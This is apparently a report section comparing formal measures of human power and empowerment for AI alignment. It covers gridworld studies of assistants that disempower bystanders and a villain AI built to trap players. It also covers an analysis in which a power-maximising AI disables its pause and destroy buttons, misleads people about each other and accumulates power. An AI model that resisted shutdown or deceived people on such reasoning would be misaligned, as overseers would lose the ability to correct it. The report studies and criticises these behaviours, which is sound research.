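Useless options are a hard case for empowerment, but even without them it can differ a fair amount from a measure based on goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random worlds in which every outcome was a possible goal, so no option was useless. They compared empowerment with a ranking based on Heitzig and Potham's measure of how well a person could attain each goal. The rank correlation was 0.58, so the two measures ordered about four in five pairs of states the same way.

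### Where empowerment and POWER disagree

Turner and colleagues compare empowerment with POWER in an appendix and use two small invented worlds to illustrate two further problems with empowerment. Both problems arise because empowerment covers only a single moment in the future.

In the first, a tram takes H from a depot to one of three stops, which H chooses, then back to the depot, and repeats this for ever. After an odd number of steps, H could be at any of the three stops, so its empowerment is 1.585 bits. After an even number, H is always at the depot, so its empowerment is zero. Empowerment therefore keeps alternating between these two values as the horizon grows. POWER avoids this problem because its discount factor gives every future step some weight.

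In the second, H spends one night in either of two villages and then settles for good in either of two cities. If each village has a road to only one city, H's first choice also fixes the second. If each village has roads to both cities, H can choose the city separately. Either way, H has two possible locations after any given number of steps, so its empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon. But its POWER, at γ = 1/2 with rewards drawn evenly between 0 and 1, is 0.62 with one road per village and 0.67 with two.

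Counting what H observes along the whole route fixes this, and Klyubin and colleagues already allowed it. H's empowerment is then 1 bit with the single roads and 2 bits with the double ones. Turner and colleagues suggest a similar fix but still prefer POWER for these models, because it is defined by how well the agent could do at each goal. But Oberman's objection that POWER mixes control with luck does not apply to empowerment, because empowerment is zero for any agent whose actions change nothing.

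### A bystander and someone else's assistant

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) uses empowerment to study how an AI system affects a person it doesn't work for. The setting has three agents: a user, an assistant that helps the user, and a bystander. For example, a manager's scheduling assistant might keep reserving the few meeting rooms, leaving none for the rest of the team, even though it isn't trying to obstruct them. In this report's terms, the bystander is H and the assistant is A.

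Yang and colleagues add up the bystander's effective empowerment over an episode, discounting later steps. They do this once with the trained assistant and once with a reference assistant in the same world. If the total is lower with the trained assistant, they say that assistant has disempowered the bystander.

They argue that measuring empowerment catches losses that other measures of side effects miss. Relative reachability, for example, penalises an AI system for making states of the world harder to reach. But a state may still be reachable only because someone else can bring it about. Suppose A takes H by the arm, rolls a die to pick one of the three rooms, and puts H in it. H may still end up in any of them, so a measure based only on which rooms remain possible shows no loss. But H's empowerment has fallen from 1.585 bits to zero, because H's own actions no longer affect which room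 H ends up in.

The contrast is weaker if we count only the states H can bring about by its own actions. In a world without chance, empowerment is the logarithm of that count, so the two measures agree. Empowerment has an advantage when outcomes are uncertain. With A at the door, H can sometimes get it open, but its empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.145 bits.

Yang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when disempowerment happens. They define a trade-off action as one that increases the user's long-run empowerment and reduces the bystander's, compared with the reference assistant. The bystander is worse off overall if the trained assistant takes such actions so often that the resulting losses exceed the bystander's other gains. Suppose the assistant takes ten more trade-off actions than the reference assistant would, and each reduces the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2 bits. If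 everything else increases it by at most 1.5 bits, the bystander loses at least 0.5 bits overall. The theorem mainly adds up gains and losses, so it shows why the frequency of trade-off actions matters but can't predict which assistants will take them.

### Disempower-Grid

To find out how often this happens, Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of small gridworlds with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each take the shortest path to a goal cell, and when one of them arrives, a new goal appears elsewhere. The assistant moves boxes and was trained either to maximise the user's empowerment or to help the user reach their goal. Yang and colleagues call the second objective goal inference, although an appendix indicates that the assistant observes the goal directly. Neither objective includes the bystander. The trained assistants are compared with one that acts at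 random.

The experiment used 400 generated layouts on a five-by-five grid, 100 for each of four capability levels. The table shows the share of layouts in which the assistant disempowered the bystander.

| What the assistant can do | Maximises the user's empowerment | Pursues the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
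| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The standard errors are about five percentage points, or two for the 96 per cent figure. The difference between the objectives could easily be chance for the two weaker assistants, but it is far too large to be chance for the two stronger ones. Both objectives ran on the same layouts, so the harm depends on the assistant's objective as well as the layout.

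Making the assistant more capable did not always increase disempowerment. Among assistants that maximised the user's empowerment, the rate of disempowerment fell from 56 to 31 per cent when the assistant could move a box without standing next to it. Yang and colleagues hypothesise that this assistant has more ways to help the user and so gets in the bystander's way less often. The power to freeze the bystander made a large difference only to the assistant that pursued the user's goal. They hypothesise that this assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise it can eliminate, while the empowerment-maximising assistant already expects the bystander to move at random when it calculates the user's empowerment.

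Yang and colleagues also watched the layouts with the most disempowerment, and found that the assistant disempowered the bystander in a different way at each level of capability. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. Another arranged boxes into a narrow passage and stayed in it. A third left a bystander trapped in a corner, because the user never needed to go there. The assistant with the power to freeze used it whenever the bystander tried to move near the user.

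### What the percentages measure

The definition counts any fall in empowerment, however small, so an assistant that raised the bystander's empowerment as often as it lowered it would score about 50 per cent. The rates of 43 and 56 per cent are close to that, and only the 96 per cent is far above it. Where the rate was 27 or 31 per cent, the bystander usually had at least as much empowerment with the trained assistant as with the random one.

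The random assistant is also a strange stand-in for no assistance. It will eventually move the box that traps the bystander in the corner, so an assistant that leaves the box alone counts as disempowering the bystander, even though the bystander would be just as trapped with no assistant at all.

Using a random assistant as the baseline can also make the trained one look good. In the three-room example, leaving all the doors open gives H 1.585 bits, and always closing one gives H 1 bit, a loss of 0.585. If the reference A picks at random from four options, closing any one of the three doors or closing none, H has 1.146 bits on average and the loss shrinks to 0.146. On the grids, the random assistant gains the same abilities as the trained one from row to row, and a random assistant that can move every box or freeze people may do the bystander considerable harm. So the drop from 56 to 31 per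 cent could partly reflect a more harmful baseline rather than a gentler trained assistant. This doesn't affect the comparison between the two objectives, which share a baseline.

I think the way Yang and colleagues estimate empowerment is a more serious problem. For each action the bystander can take, their program simulates the bystander taking it while everyone else moves at random. Everyone, including the bystander, then moves at random for two more steps. Finally, the program calculates how much the bystander's final position reveals about its first action, assuming every first action is equally likely.

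The quantity measured in the simulation isn't effective empowerment as Yang and colleagues define it, because the simulated bystander doesn't follow its real policy. It may be more useful, though, because the real bystander is a planner whose goal is part of the state, so its effective empowerment over a single step would be zero wherever it stood. Yang and colleagues say that of two people in locked rooms, the one with a key has more effective empowerment even if that person never leaves. This is true of empowerment, but not of a quantity based on what people actually do.

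The trained assistant doesn't follow its real policy in the simulation either, so it affects the estimate only through the situations it has already created. If it stands aside until the bystander moves and then blocks the way, the estimate doesn't reflect the blocking until it has happened. But the measure was supposed to differ from reachability by capturing this kind of reaction, in which different actions by the bystander all lead to the same result. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about that advantage. They mostly measure how much room the bystander has to move. They also capture the full effect of freezing, because only the first action varies and a frozen bystander's first action has no effect.

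The rates also depend on the choice of layouts. The generator always starts the user in a spot with few ways out, puts boxes beside it, and rejects layouts in which the boxes cut the bystander off from its goal. This gives the assistant something useful to do, but it means the rates can't be read as estimates for shared spaces in general. In a separate trial where agents had to collect a key first, an assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of 110 layouts, a far higher rate than the same objective produced in any row of the table.

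That trial tested a remedy, an assistant that maximised the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. It raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of the 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander reached more goals, but the user reached fewer. Yang and colleagues point out that nobody has a principled way to set the weights in such a sum, and that the assistant would have to know what actions each bystander can take.

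The user and the bystander never learn how the assistant behaves. A person who was frozen every time they came near the user would soon keep away, which might restore their influence over their own movements but would cut them off from part of the grid. Yang and colleagues leave adaptive bystanders to future work, so the experiments don't show whether adapting would reduce the loss or only replace it with a different one.

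### When agents' influence collides

H's empowerment can fall even if A closes off none of H's options. *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* reports that an agent loses empowerment when it interacts with another agent whose behaviour it can't accurately predict. Agents that maximise their own empowerment therefore avoid colliding with others, although nobody programmed them to.

*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* builds a general method on this idea, by treating each agent's actions as a signal to its own future and as interference for everyone else. In the simplest case, with one signal and random noise of the usual bell-curve kind,

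empowerment = ½ · log₂ [ 1 + signal / (noise + interference) ]

If H's signal has strength 15 and the background noise has strength 1, H has ½ · log₂ 16 = 2 bits. If A adds interference of strength 4, H has only ½ · log₂ 4 = 1 bit. The interference depends on the range of actions A could use to exert influence, not on what A actually does. So if A could shake the table, it lowers H's figure even when it keeps still, much as Pettit's kindly master makes a slave less free.

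When two agents joined by a tendon each maximised their own empowerment, one dominated the other if their strengths were unequal, and they cooperated if their strengths were similar. In a simulated flock of 125 agents doing the same, the group split into two bands heading in opposite directions. Both results come from simple physical models, but the first suggests that A might dominate a much weaker H.

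A can also reduce H's empowerment on purpose. In *New And Surprising Ways to Be Mean*, Guckelsberger, Salge and Togelius (2018) designed a computer-game villain that looks three steps ahead and tries to raise its own empowerment while lowering the player's. The villain also gives some weight to transfer empowerment, their term for one agent's influence on what another perceives, so it stays close enough to interfere.

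Nobody told the villain how to harm the player, but it found several ways. It stood in the player's path. Once it could push, it shoved the player into lava and blocked every way back. When it could trigger distant turrets, it shot the player from the far side of a wall.

Guckelsberger and colleagues then gave the villain the power to heal. It still pushed the player into the lava, but healed the player just before death, leaving the player too little health to get out. This added to the villain's own empowerment, because it could still control a living captive. When they gave the villain's own empowerment less weight, it let the player die.

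They judged these behaviours by watching example games and did not measure how often each one occurred. The villain also expected the player to move at random, so it had no reason to anticipate escape attempts. Even so, the healing shows that a low score gives little information about H's situation, because a captive player and a dead one both have almost no empowerment, although the captive could still be rescued.

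## How many goals an agent can still reach

Empowerment ignores what H might want, and POWER assumes that H always finds the best policy. In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) proposed a measure that avoids both problems by counting the goals a person would actually reach. They meant it as an objective for AI systems, so that an A built on it would try only to raise people's power. This section explains the version that Heitzig and Potham (2026) derived from axioms in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*.

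### Capability and power

A goal in this measure is a set of world states, and H attains the goal when the world enters any of them. H can't half attain a goal. H's capability for a goal g is 1 in any state that belongs to g. In other states it is

C_g(s) = γ · E[ C_g(s′) ]

where E averages over the possible next states s′, given that H is pursuing g and A follows its policy. If the world ends without H having attained g, the capability is 0. Capability is therefore a discounted probability of success. At γ = 0.9, a goal that H is sure to reach in three steps has a capability of 0.9³ = 0.73, and one that H reaches in three steps half the time has 0.36.

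The calculation requires a model of how H would pursue each goal, including H's habits and mistakes. Heitzig and Potham assume that A does not know or guess H's goal, but can react to what H does.

H's power, in bits, is

I(s) = log₂ Σ C_g(s)^ζ

where the sum runs over all the goals H might have and ζ is a number greater than 1. If H can reach k goals for certain and no others, and we ignore discounting, H's power is log₂ k.

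### What the axioms fix

Heitzig and Potham list conditions that a measure of power should meet and prove that these lead to the formula for I.

| What the axioms demand | What they fix |
|---|---|
| Every goal counts alike, more capability means more power, a goal with equal capability in two states doesn't affect their ranking, and adding an unreachable goal changes nothing | A sum over goals |
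| Power rises if H becomes better at a goal it was already good at and equally worse at one it was less good at | Extra weight for high capabilities |
| Multiplying all capabilities by the same factor never changes which of two states gives H more power | The exponent ζ, greater than 1 |
| H's powers in two worlds that don't affect each other add up | The logarithm |

The axioms for capability are less conclusive. They require capability to depend only on the probabilities of what happens, to be 0 exactly when H can't reach the goal, and to follow from the capabilities one step later. Several formulas satisfy these axioms, and Heitzig and Potham say they chose the simplest for pragmatic reasons.

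The axioms don't determine the value of ζ either. Heitzig and Potham prefer 2 because it makes the scale symmetric. If H can choose freely among three rooms, H's power is log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. If A chooses H's room by rolling a die, each capability is 1/3, and at ζ = 2 H's power is −1.585 bits.

The measure in the first row of the table counts each goal once. This is a strong value judgement, because reaching a hospital then counts for no more than reaching a particular park bench. Oberman calls this measure the closest construction to his own, but he refuses to weight goals, and counting each goal once gives them all equal weight.

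### The cost of an unpredictable A

We can apply the measure to the three-room example by making each room a goal, with ζ = 2, no discounting and an H that makes no mistakes. (Heitzig and Potham normally require every state to belong to some goal, including the one in which H is still outside. The example drops that requirement, as they do when they compare their measure with empowerment.)

If H knows which door A will close, H's capabilities are 1, 1 and 0. Their squares add up to 2, so H has 1 bit of power. If A picks the door at random, H can reach each room with probability 2/3, even if H sees the doors before choosing. The squares then add up to 3 · 4/9 = 4/3, so H has 0.415 bits.

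| What A does | Average capability | Empowerment | Power at ζ = 1 | Power at ζ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves all doors open | 1 | 1.585 | 1.585 | 1.585 |
| Closes a door H knows in advance | 2/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Closes a door at random | 2/3 | 0.667 | 1 | 0.415 |

The average capability is POWER averaged over the three goals. It is 2/3 whether or not H can predict A, so the loss of 0.585 bits at ζ = 2 is entirely a penalty for A's unpredictability. The penalty disappears once A has acted, because H then has two open rooms and 1 bit of power whichever door A closed. Closing the door therefore raises H's power, although it gives H nothing new to do.

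The best argument for such a charge is that people can adapt their goals to their circumstances. Someone who knows which two rooms will stay open can pick a project that needs only those rooms and be sure of finishing it. But someone who already has a goal succeeds two times in three whether or not A is predictable.

Squaring the probabilities can also lead A to make people worse off. Suppose H has a 50 per cent chance of reaching each of 100 goals. The squared probabilities add up to 25. An A that maximises H's power would rather make 26 of the goals certain and the other 74 impossible, because that raises the total to 26. If H is equally likely to have any of the 100 goals, H's chance of success falls from 50 to 26 per cent.

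### Where it differs from empowerment

Empowerment also falls when A picks the door at random, but only to 0.667 bits. This figure treats H's whole plan as its action, for example going to the first room, or to the second if the first is closed. Heitzig and Potham prove that for a single decision, with every outcome a goal, ζ = 1 and a perfectly rational H, their measure is never lower than empowerment. The figures in the table agree with this. For higher values of ζ, their measure is at least empowerment minus (ζ − 1) times the uncertainty that remains about the outcome once we know H's action. With the random door and ζ = 2, this lower bound is 0.667 − 0.918 = −0.251 bits.

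The inequality can fail if H makes mistakes. Suppose all three doors are open, but H enters the intended room only half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. Every capability is then 1/2. At ζ = 1, H's power is log₂ 1.5 = 0.585 bits, below its empowerment of 1.585. Empowerment is unchanged because H's actions still completely determine the outcome, even though H often takes the wrong action. The lower figure seems more useful for judging how a real person would fare, provided the model of the person's mistakes is right.

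### A robot, a key and a locked door

Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper includes one small experiment. In a gridworld, a simulated human's goal is to reach a green square behind a locked door, which only the robot can open. The robot has no information about the green square and counts every open cell as a possible goal.

In training, the program first learned how the human would move towards each possible goal, with extra reward for steps that brought the human closer. It then kept that behaviour fixed and trained the robot to increase the human's long-term power, with ζ = 2 and a discount factor of 0.99. Heitzig and Potham found that in all five runs, which differed only in their random numbers, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way so that the human could pass.

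The robot worked out this sequence without any reward for the individual steps. The paper doesn't compare it with robots trained on other objectives. A robot that maximised the human's empowerment would have had much the same reasons to open the door and step aside, since both actions let the human reach more cells. The robot's model of the human was also exactly right, because the simulated human was that model. The map had no second person and no pause button, so the robot couldn't show the less welcome behaviour that Heitzig and Potham expect. Their 2026 paper leaves experiments to a companion paper.

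### What A would do to raise the number

In the full proposal, A maximises a long-term total of power that gives extra weight to the people who have the least. It does so "softly", meaning it usually but not always takes the action with the highest score. Heitzig and Potham expect their formula to miss some important aspects of power, and hope softness will keep A from driving those aspects to extremes.

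They predict how such an A would behave, with different degrees of support.

| Predicted behaviour | Support |
|---|---|
| Limits how many options it offers | Derived for a single choice |
| Asks for confirmation before obeying | Derived for a simple game with two possible orders |
| Commits itself in advance to how it will respond | Proved for one perfectly rational person and an A that always takes the best action |
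| Allows pausing but prevents its own destruction | Derived in a small model, for most settings |
| Follows social norms, withholds means of self-harm, gains power itself, misleads people about each other | Conjectured in general, with small worked examples in the 2025 paper |
| Teaches people, informs them and settles conflicts fairly | Intuition |

Asking for confirmation protects people from their own slips and keeps their options open a little longer. Suppose H gives the wrong order one time in ten and has a discount factor of 0.99. If A obeys at once, H's capability for the intended result is 0.891. If A asks once, it rises to 0.964, and if A asks twice, it falls to 0.958 because of the delay. A therefore asks once and then obeys, since H could never attain the goal if A went on asking. (The 2025 paper has A asking twice, because its formula leaves out the delay in the first round.)

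Commitments help because H can use A well only if H knows how A will respond. In one of the 2025 examples, A can perform either of two tasks and H has two buttons. If A ignores the buttons and performs one task, H has 0 bits of power. If A labels the buttons and commits to obeying them, a rational H can get either task and has 1 bit. But if A keeps secret what the buttons do, H has to press one at random and has −1 bit.

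Heitzig and Potham say that A will avoid overwhelming people with options, but the menu they calculate as best can still be long enough that H often picks the wrong option. They put the best number of options at (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably H picks what it wants. At ζ = 2 and β = 3, that is 19 options, and H picks the intended one only 53 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent if there were two options. At ζ = 2, H's success rate with the best menu is always close to one half, unless H is so unreliable that the menu has only a few options.

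### Pausing and destroying A

In the model of pausing, H can reach y goals with A's help and x goals without it. A working pause button adds one goal, because H can also decide whether A runs, but H loses A's help while A is paused. Heitzig and Potham find that when y = 100, x = 90 and A is far-sighted, A keeps the button working if it expects H to use the button on fewer than about one turn in eleven.

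Pressing a destroy button would set H back more than pausing A, since H would never get A's help back. Suppose A expects H to pause it on one turn in a hundred and destroy it on one in a thousand. In the 2025 paper's calculation, A leaves the destroy button working only if H could reach at least 92 of the 100 goals alone.

The 2025 paper also concluded that A would disable both buttons only if H could achieve very little without A, and gave a threshold of about one goal out of 100. But with the same settings, including a one per cent chance of pausing per turn, the formulas in the 2026 paper imply that A disables both buttons whenever H could reach fewer than about 49 goals alone.

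This result is worrying because A estimates x and y itself. If H could reach 90 goals alone but A believes the number is 40, A will disable its pause button. People would have especially good reason to pause an A that overrates its usefulness this badly. Heitzig and Potham describe their A as corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction, but it does so only if it judges that people would lose little by correcting it.

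### Deception, protection and accidental power

One of the 2025 examples shows why A might mislead people. Two people each choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each achieves their goal with probability 3/4. If only one defects, that person succeeds with probability 1 and the other with probability 1/3. If both defect, each succeeds with probability 1/6. A person who expects the other to defect therefore does better by cooperating, so if A convinces each that the other will defect, both cooperate and each succeeds with probability 3/4. With correct beliefs, they would reach an equilibrium where one succeeds with probability 1 and the other with probability 1/3. A prefers the false beliefs because they lead to a higher average probability of success and a more equal result.

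Heitzig and Potham are not sure that this is undesirable, since it happens only when it increases their measure of people's power. But the measure doesn't count being deceived as a loss in itself, so this defence holds only if the measure is complete. As a remedy, they suggest penalising A for any gap between what people believe about each other and how those people are likely to behave.

Another example is a pill that puts H into a permanent coma. Having the pill gives H one more option, but taking it removes nearly all the others. If H can reach about 100 goals while awake and A is far-sighted, A provides the pill only if the chance that H takes it on any turn is less than about one in a million. Few people would object to A withholding such a pill, but the same reasoning would apply to any irreversible choice that leaves someone with fewer options, including choices people make deliberately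 and don't regret.

A can also gain power without seeking it. In a third example, A opens boxes of switches that control parts of the world, and H can read the labels on fewer than half the switches in each box. A hands over the readable switches and keeps the rest, because handing them over would delay the next box without helping H. A ends up with more power than H even though it raises H's power as fast as it can. If the next box opens only after A has used its own switches, A will use them. A soft maximiser may sometimes use a destructive switch, because it gives every available action some probability.

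A less ambitious option is to use the measure to limit what A may do. In an appendix to the 2026 paper, A pursues its user's goals by other means but takes only actions that it doesn't expect to reduce people's long-term power. This would remove the incentive to push the number ever higher. However, Heitzig and Potham warn that in some situations no action may satisfy such a constraint.

### Which goals count

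Power depends on how finely the designers divide up the goals. Suppose the first of the three rooms contains seven chairs, and the designers list sitting in each chair as a separate goal but count each of the other two rooms as one goal. If A has to close one door, closing the first leaves H with two goals, or 1 bit of power, while closing either of the others leaves eight goals, or 3 bits. A will keep the first room open even if H has no interest in chairs. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge this kind of distortion and say that a separate list of goals can also be manipulated.

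They therefore consider making every possible state of the world a goal. There would then be no list of goals to tamper with, but this brings back the main defect of empowerment. In Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' example, a robot that maximises Heitzig and Potham's measure would give the person access to the real goals if only those counted, but would choose the useless switches if every final state counted. The number of states also depends on how much detail A's model of the world contains, which is partly why the 2025 paper had rejected single states as goals.

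Heitzig and Potham also mention weighting each goal by how likely H is to have it, and letting A update the weights as it observes H. This would make the chairs count for less. But A would then have to form beliefs about what people want, and they designed the measure to avoid relying on such beliefs.

### Who supplies the model of H?

H's calculated power also depends on the model of H's behaviour, which A may hold and update itself. With all three doors open and ζ = 2, H has −0.415 bits if it is modelled as erring half the time and 1.585 bits if it is modelled as never erring. A could therefore raise the figure by 2 bits without doing anything for H, by switching from the first model to the second. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce "convenient" but inaccurate models, leading to "wishful thinking", particularly about human behaviour. They call for independent experts to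 try to break the approach.

Underrating H causes the opposite problem. If H's reliability is really β = 3 but A believes it is 1, A offers two options instead of 19 and calculates that this is the best it can do for H.

In the 2025 paper's model, H plans as if A will take the worst action that A hasn't ruled out by a commitment. Heitzig and Potham don't intend the model to be fully realistic, and explain that they chose this assumption to give A an incentive to make commitments. A then calculates H's capabilities using its own real policy, so the pessimism affects only what H does. The assumption may make A behave better, but it makes the resulting number a less reliable estimate of the power a real person has.

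A fully specified model can give more than one value for power. The 2025 paper describes a person who can keep a reward or give it up for good, while a robot does nothing. If the person expects to choose badly later, keeping the reward looks barely worthwhile now, so the person often does choose badly. More confident expectations can also be self-fulfilling, and for some settings the equations have three solutions. The 2026 paper avoids multiple solutions by taking H's behaviour as given and considering only worlds that never return to an earlier state.

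The measure also counts everything H can do with A's help as H's own power, so A has no particular reason to keep people from depending on it. Heitzig and Potham suggest making A plan as if there were a small probability, at any time, that it would stop working or turn against people. A would then have a reason to leave people with abilities that don't depend on it.

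## Comparing power between different agents

Nearly all the figures so far compare H with itself, in the same world with and without A. H's possible goals, its actions and the units of its rewards stay the same, so any difference comes from A. Even this comparison gets harder if living with A changes what H wants. Oberman measures every loss by the goals the person started with and leaves changes in those goals to future work.

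Comparing two people's power is harder, because they want different things and there is no natural unit for comparing their rewards. An AI that serves several people still has to make the comparison to decide whom to help. But people have similar bodies and live at a similar pace, so we can at least ask how each would do in the other's place.

That question makes much less sense for a human and an AI. An AI might act a thousand times a second, need no food or shelter, and care about outcomes that no human could perceive.

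### Scale and zero point

In the three-room example, an A that closes a room it wants for itself lowers H's average value from 1 to 5/6, so H keeps 5/6 of its value. If we multiply all of H's rewards by 10, these values become 10 and 8.33, and H still keeps 5/6. If instead we add 1 to each reward, the rooms are worth 2, 3/2 and 1. H's average value then falls from 2 to 11/6, so H appears to keep 11/12, even though it would make the same choices as before and nothing real has changed. We could make any loss look negligible by adding a large enough number.

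POWER has the same weakness. Adding a constant to every reward raises an agent's POWER in every state by that constant, so the difference between two POWERs stays the same but their ratio changes. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant preserves the ratio and changes any nonzero difference.

Range normalisation fixes both ends of the scale:

normalised value = (value − worst outcome) / (best outcome − worst outcome)

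With the rewards of 2, 3/2 and 1, H's normalised value is (11/6 − 1)/(2 − 1) = 5/6, as it was at the start.

The answer now depends on which outcomes we include. Suppose the building also has a flooded cellar, which H values at −9 and would never choose to enter. On the original rewards, the range grows from 1 to 10, and H keeps 59/60. That might be reasonable if A could throw H into the cellar, because staying out of it would then be a large part of what H still has. If nobody could ever end up there, including the cellar just makes H's loss look smaller than it is.

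We need a common scale even for a single agent if we average over its possible goals. Suppose we happen to score the goals that favour the first room with numbers ten times as large as those for the other goals. H then keeps 58 per cent of its average value if A closes the first room, but 96 per cent if A closes the second. Turner and colleagues limit this effect in their examples by drawing every reward from the same range.

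### Whose goals count for how much

Variance normalisation is the main alternative. It subtracts a person's average value over all outcomes from each of their values, then divides by the standard deviation, which measures how widely those values are spread. The scale then depends on all the outcomes rather than only the best and worst.

The two methods can give opposite advice. Suppose a building has ten rooms. A musician assigns a value of 1 to the only room with a piano and 0 to the other nine. A reader assigns a value of 1 to each of five quiet rooms and 0 to the rest. Agent A can raise either the musician's chance of getting a suitable room by 50 percentage points or the reader's by 70.

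Both people's values already run from 0 to 1, so range normalisation leaves the gains at 0.5 for the musician and 0.7 for the reader, and A should help the reader. Variance normalisation divides each gain by that person's standard deviation, which is 0.3 for the musician and 0.5 for the reader. The gains become 0.5/0.3 = 1.67 and 0.7/0.5 = 1.4, so A should help the musician.

Under range normalisation, the step from the worst outcome to the best counts equally for everyone. Under variance normalisation, everyone has the same overall stake in which outcome occurs, so if a person cares about only one outcome, getting it counts for more. More data about the people being compared would not settle which method is right, because the choice is partly a judgement about how much each person's goals should count.

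Variance normalisation also depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. If we list nine seats in the piano room as nine separate outcomes, half of the eighteen outcomes are now good for the musician. Her gain falls to 1.0 and the reader's becomes about 1.56, so A should help the reader instead. Such duplicates don't affect range normalisation, but a single extreme value can easily distort it, as in the cellar example.

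Heitzig and Potham do not use rewards. They argue that a capability has a natural range from 0 to 1. This range prevents disputes about units and stops a "utility monster", a being with unlimited utility, from outweighing everyone else. But counting the hospital and the park bench equally as goals involves the same kind of judgement as range normalisation, applied to each goal separately.

### Differences that remain on a common scale

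Suppose A opens three of the ten rooms at random and closes the others. The musician finds the piano room open 30 per cent of the time, while the reader finds at least one quiet room open 92 per cent of the time. Both face the same doors and have values between 0 and 1. The reader does better only because, like the contented prisoner, he is easier to satisfy.

We could compare only their positions by using one reward distribution for both people. The result would describe how well someone with average goals would do in each position, which may not match how well either person would do. For a human and an AI, it is not even clear what average goals would be.

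The planning horizon can also reverse a comparison. Suppose one worker can choose between two jobs for the coming year, but will have no choice after that. Another has no choice this year, but will then choose one of three jobs for life. If each job's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, and each time step is a year, the first worker has more POWER at discount factors below 0.4 and the second has more above 0.4. If the workers also differ in patience, we have to decide whose discount factor to use.

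The length of a step also matters when one agent is an AI. Suppose H takes one step a minute and A takes one step a second, and each needs ten minutes to reach a goal. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, H's capability in Heitzig and Potham's sense is 0.99¹⁰ = 0.90, while A's is 0.99⁶⁰⁰ = 0.002. A appears almost powerless because it takes steps more often. Discounting by the minute fixes this only if a minute's delay matters equally to both agents.

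A comparison of power should preserve some differences between agents. A person who can walk has more options at the foot of a staircase than a person in a wheelchair, and a measure that adjusted for their different sets of actions would hide a real inequality. An AI's speed may be a similar case. If A can finish in one minute what takes H ten, A has an advantage that any useful measure should reflect.

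### Correlations and bits

Harris and simonsdsuo compared two agents by correlating their POWERs across states. This avoids the scale problem, because adding a constant to one agent's POWER, or multiplying it by a positive number, leaves the correlation unchanged. But we can't use a correlation to determine which agent has more power, or whether A gains more from a move than H loses. The correlation also depends on which states we include, so adding many that neither agent would ever visit could change it.

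Measures in bits do not use rewards, so there are none to rescale. Heitzig and Potham compare their measure directly with empowerment because both are logarithms based on probabilities and neither can exceed log₂ k when there are k outcomes. But their measure counts goals, whereas empowerment counts outcomes that the agent can tell apart.

Even within one measure, a bit can stand for very different things. An AI that can put a display into any of 1,024 settings has 10 bits of empowerment, and a patient who can accept or refuse an operation has 1 bit, but the AI's choice does not matter ten times as much as the patient's. An AI with better sensors could tell more settings apart and would score even higher.

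An agent that loses half its options loses 1 bit of power, whether it goes from two options to one or from 2,000 to 1,000. This may be a sensible way to count, since losing one of only two options seems worse than the number lost suggests. But bits can be used to compare power between agents only if the outcomes matter about equally to them, which depends on who lists the outcomes and how finely they divide them.

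### Ranking positions without numbers

We can avoid a common scale by asking only which of two positions offers more, not how much more. Oberman's dominance order, from the first section, does this by requiring the better position to be at least as good for every goal. He also defines the order by futures, where a future is the share of discounted time an agent spends in each state and what it does there. One position is then at least as powerful as another if it allows every future the other allows.

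The two definitions are equivalent. If the first position allows every future that the second does, an agent in the first can copy anything an agent in the second would do, so it does at least as well for any goal.

The converse also holds. If the second position is never better under any utility function, it can't allow a future that the first position doesn't. This is because an agent can mix its policies at random, so the futures open to it form a solid shape without dents. If the second position allowed a future outside the first position's shape, a flat surface could separate that future from the whole shape. The direction in which this surface faces would define a utility function under which the second position is better.

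The order can't rank two different states, because Oberman counts the present moment as part of the future. Under the goal of being in state x, an agent already at x always does better than an agent elsewhere, who would need at least one step to get there. So each state beats every other state under at least one goal. Counting from the next step on, as POWER does, solves the problem. Oberman's theorem about influence holds without this change, because it compares a single state at two levels of influence.

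In the three-room example, having all the doors open is better than having any one closed. But we can't rank closing the first door against closing the second, because someone who prefers the first room would rather have the second door closed, and someone who prefers the second room would rather have the first closed. So we can use the order to tell that A took something from H, but not which of two closures was the greater loss.

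The order also ranks a smaller share of pairs as the number of rooms grows. With three rooms, there are seven ways to leave at least one door open, and the order ranks 57 per cent of the pairs of these. With ten rooms it ranks 11 per cent, and with twenty it ranks 0.6 per cent.

Oberman points out that any measure that never falls when an agent gains futures must agree with the order wherever the order ranks two positions. A finding that holds in the order therefore does not depend on the choice of goals or scale, but there may be few such findings in a rich world.

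Agents can have equal power by one definition and unequal power by a more detailed one. Van Benthem, Bezhanishvili and Enqvist give an example in *A New Game Equivalence, its Logic and Algebra*, which we restate with rooms. In one game, A either puts H in room 1 or lets H choose between rooms 2 and 3. In the other, H asks for room 2 or room 3, and A then either grants the request or puts H in room 1.

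In both games, A can force room 1 or rule it out, and H can rule out room 2 or room 3. The usual definition counts only what each player can force, so the players' powers are the same in both games. But in the second game, A can grant a request for room 2 and answer a request for room 3 with room 1, which lets H choose between rooms 1 and 2. A cannot give H that choice in the first game. Van Benthem and colleagues call these finer abilities basic powers, which take into account what the other player can still decide.

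### Why no ranking covers every choice

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, shows that there is a limit to how far we can extend the dominance order towards ranking everything. He considers agents that choose between options, each of which offers a set of lotteries. A lottery gives the probability of each final outcome.

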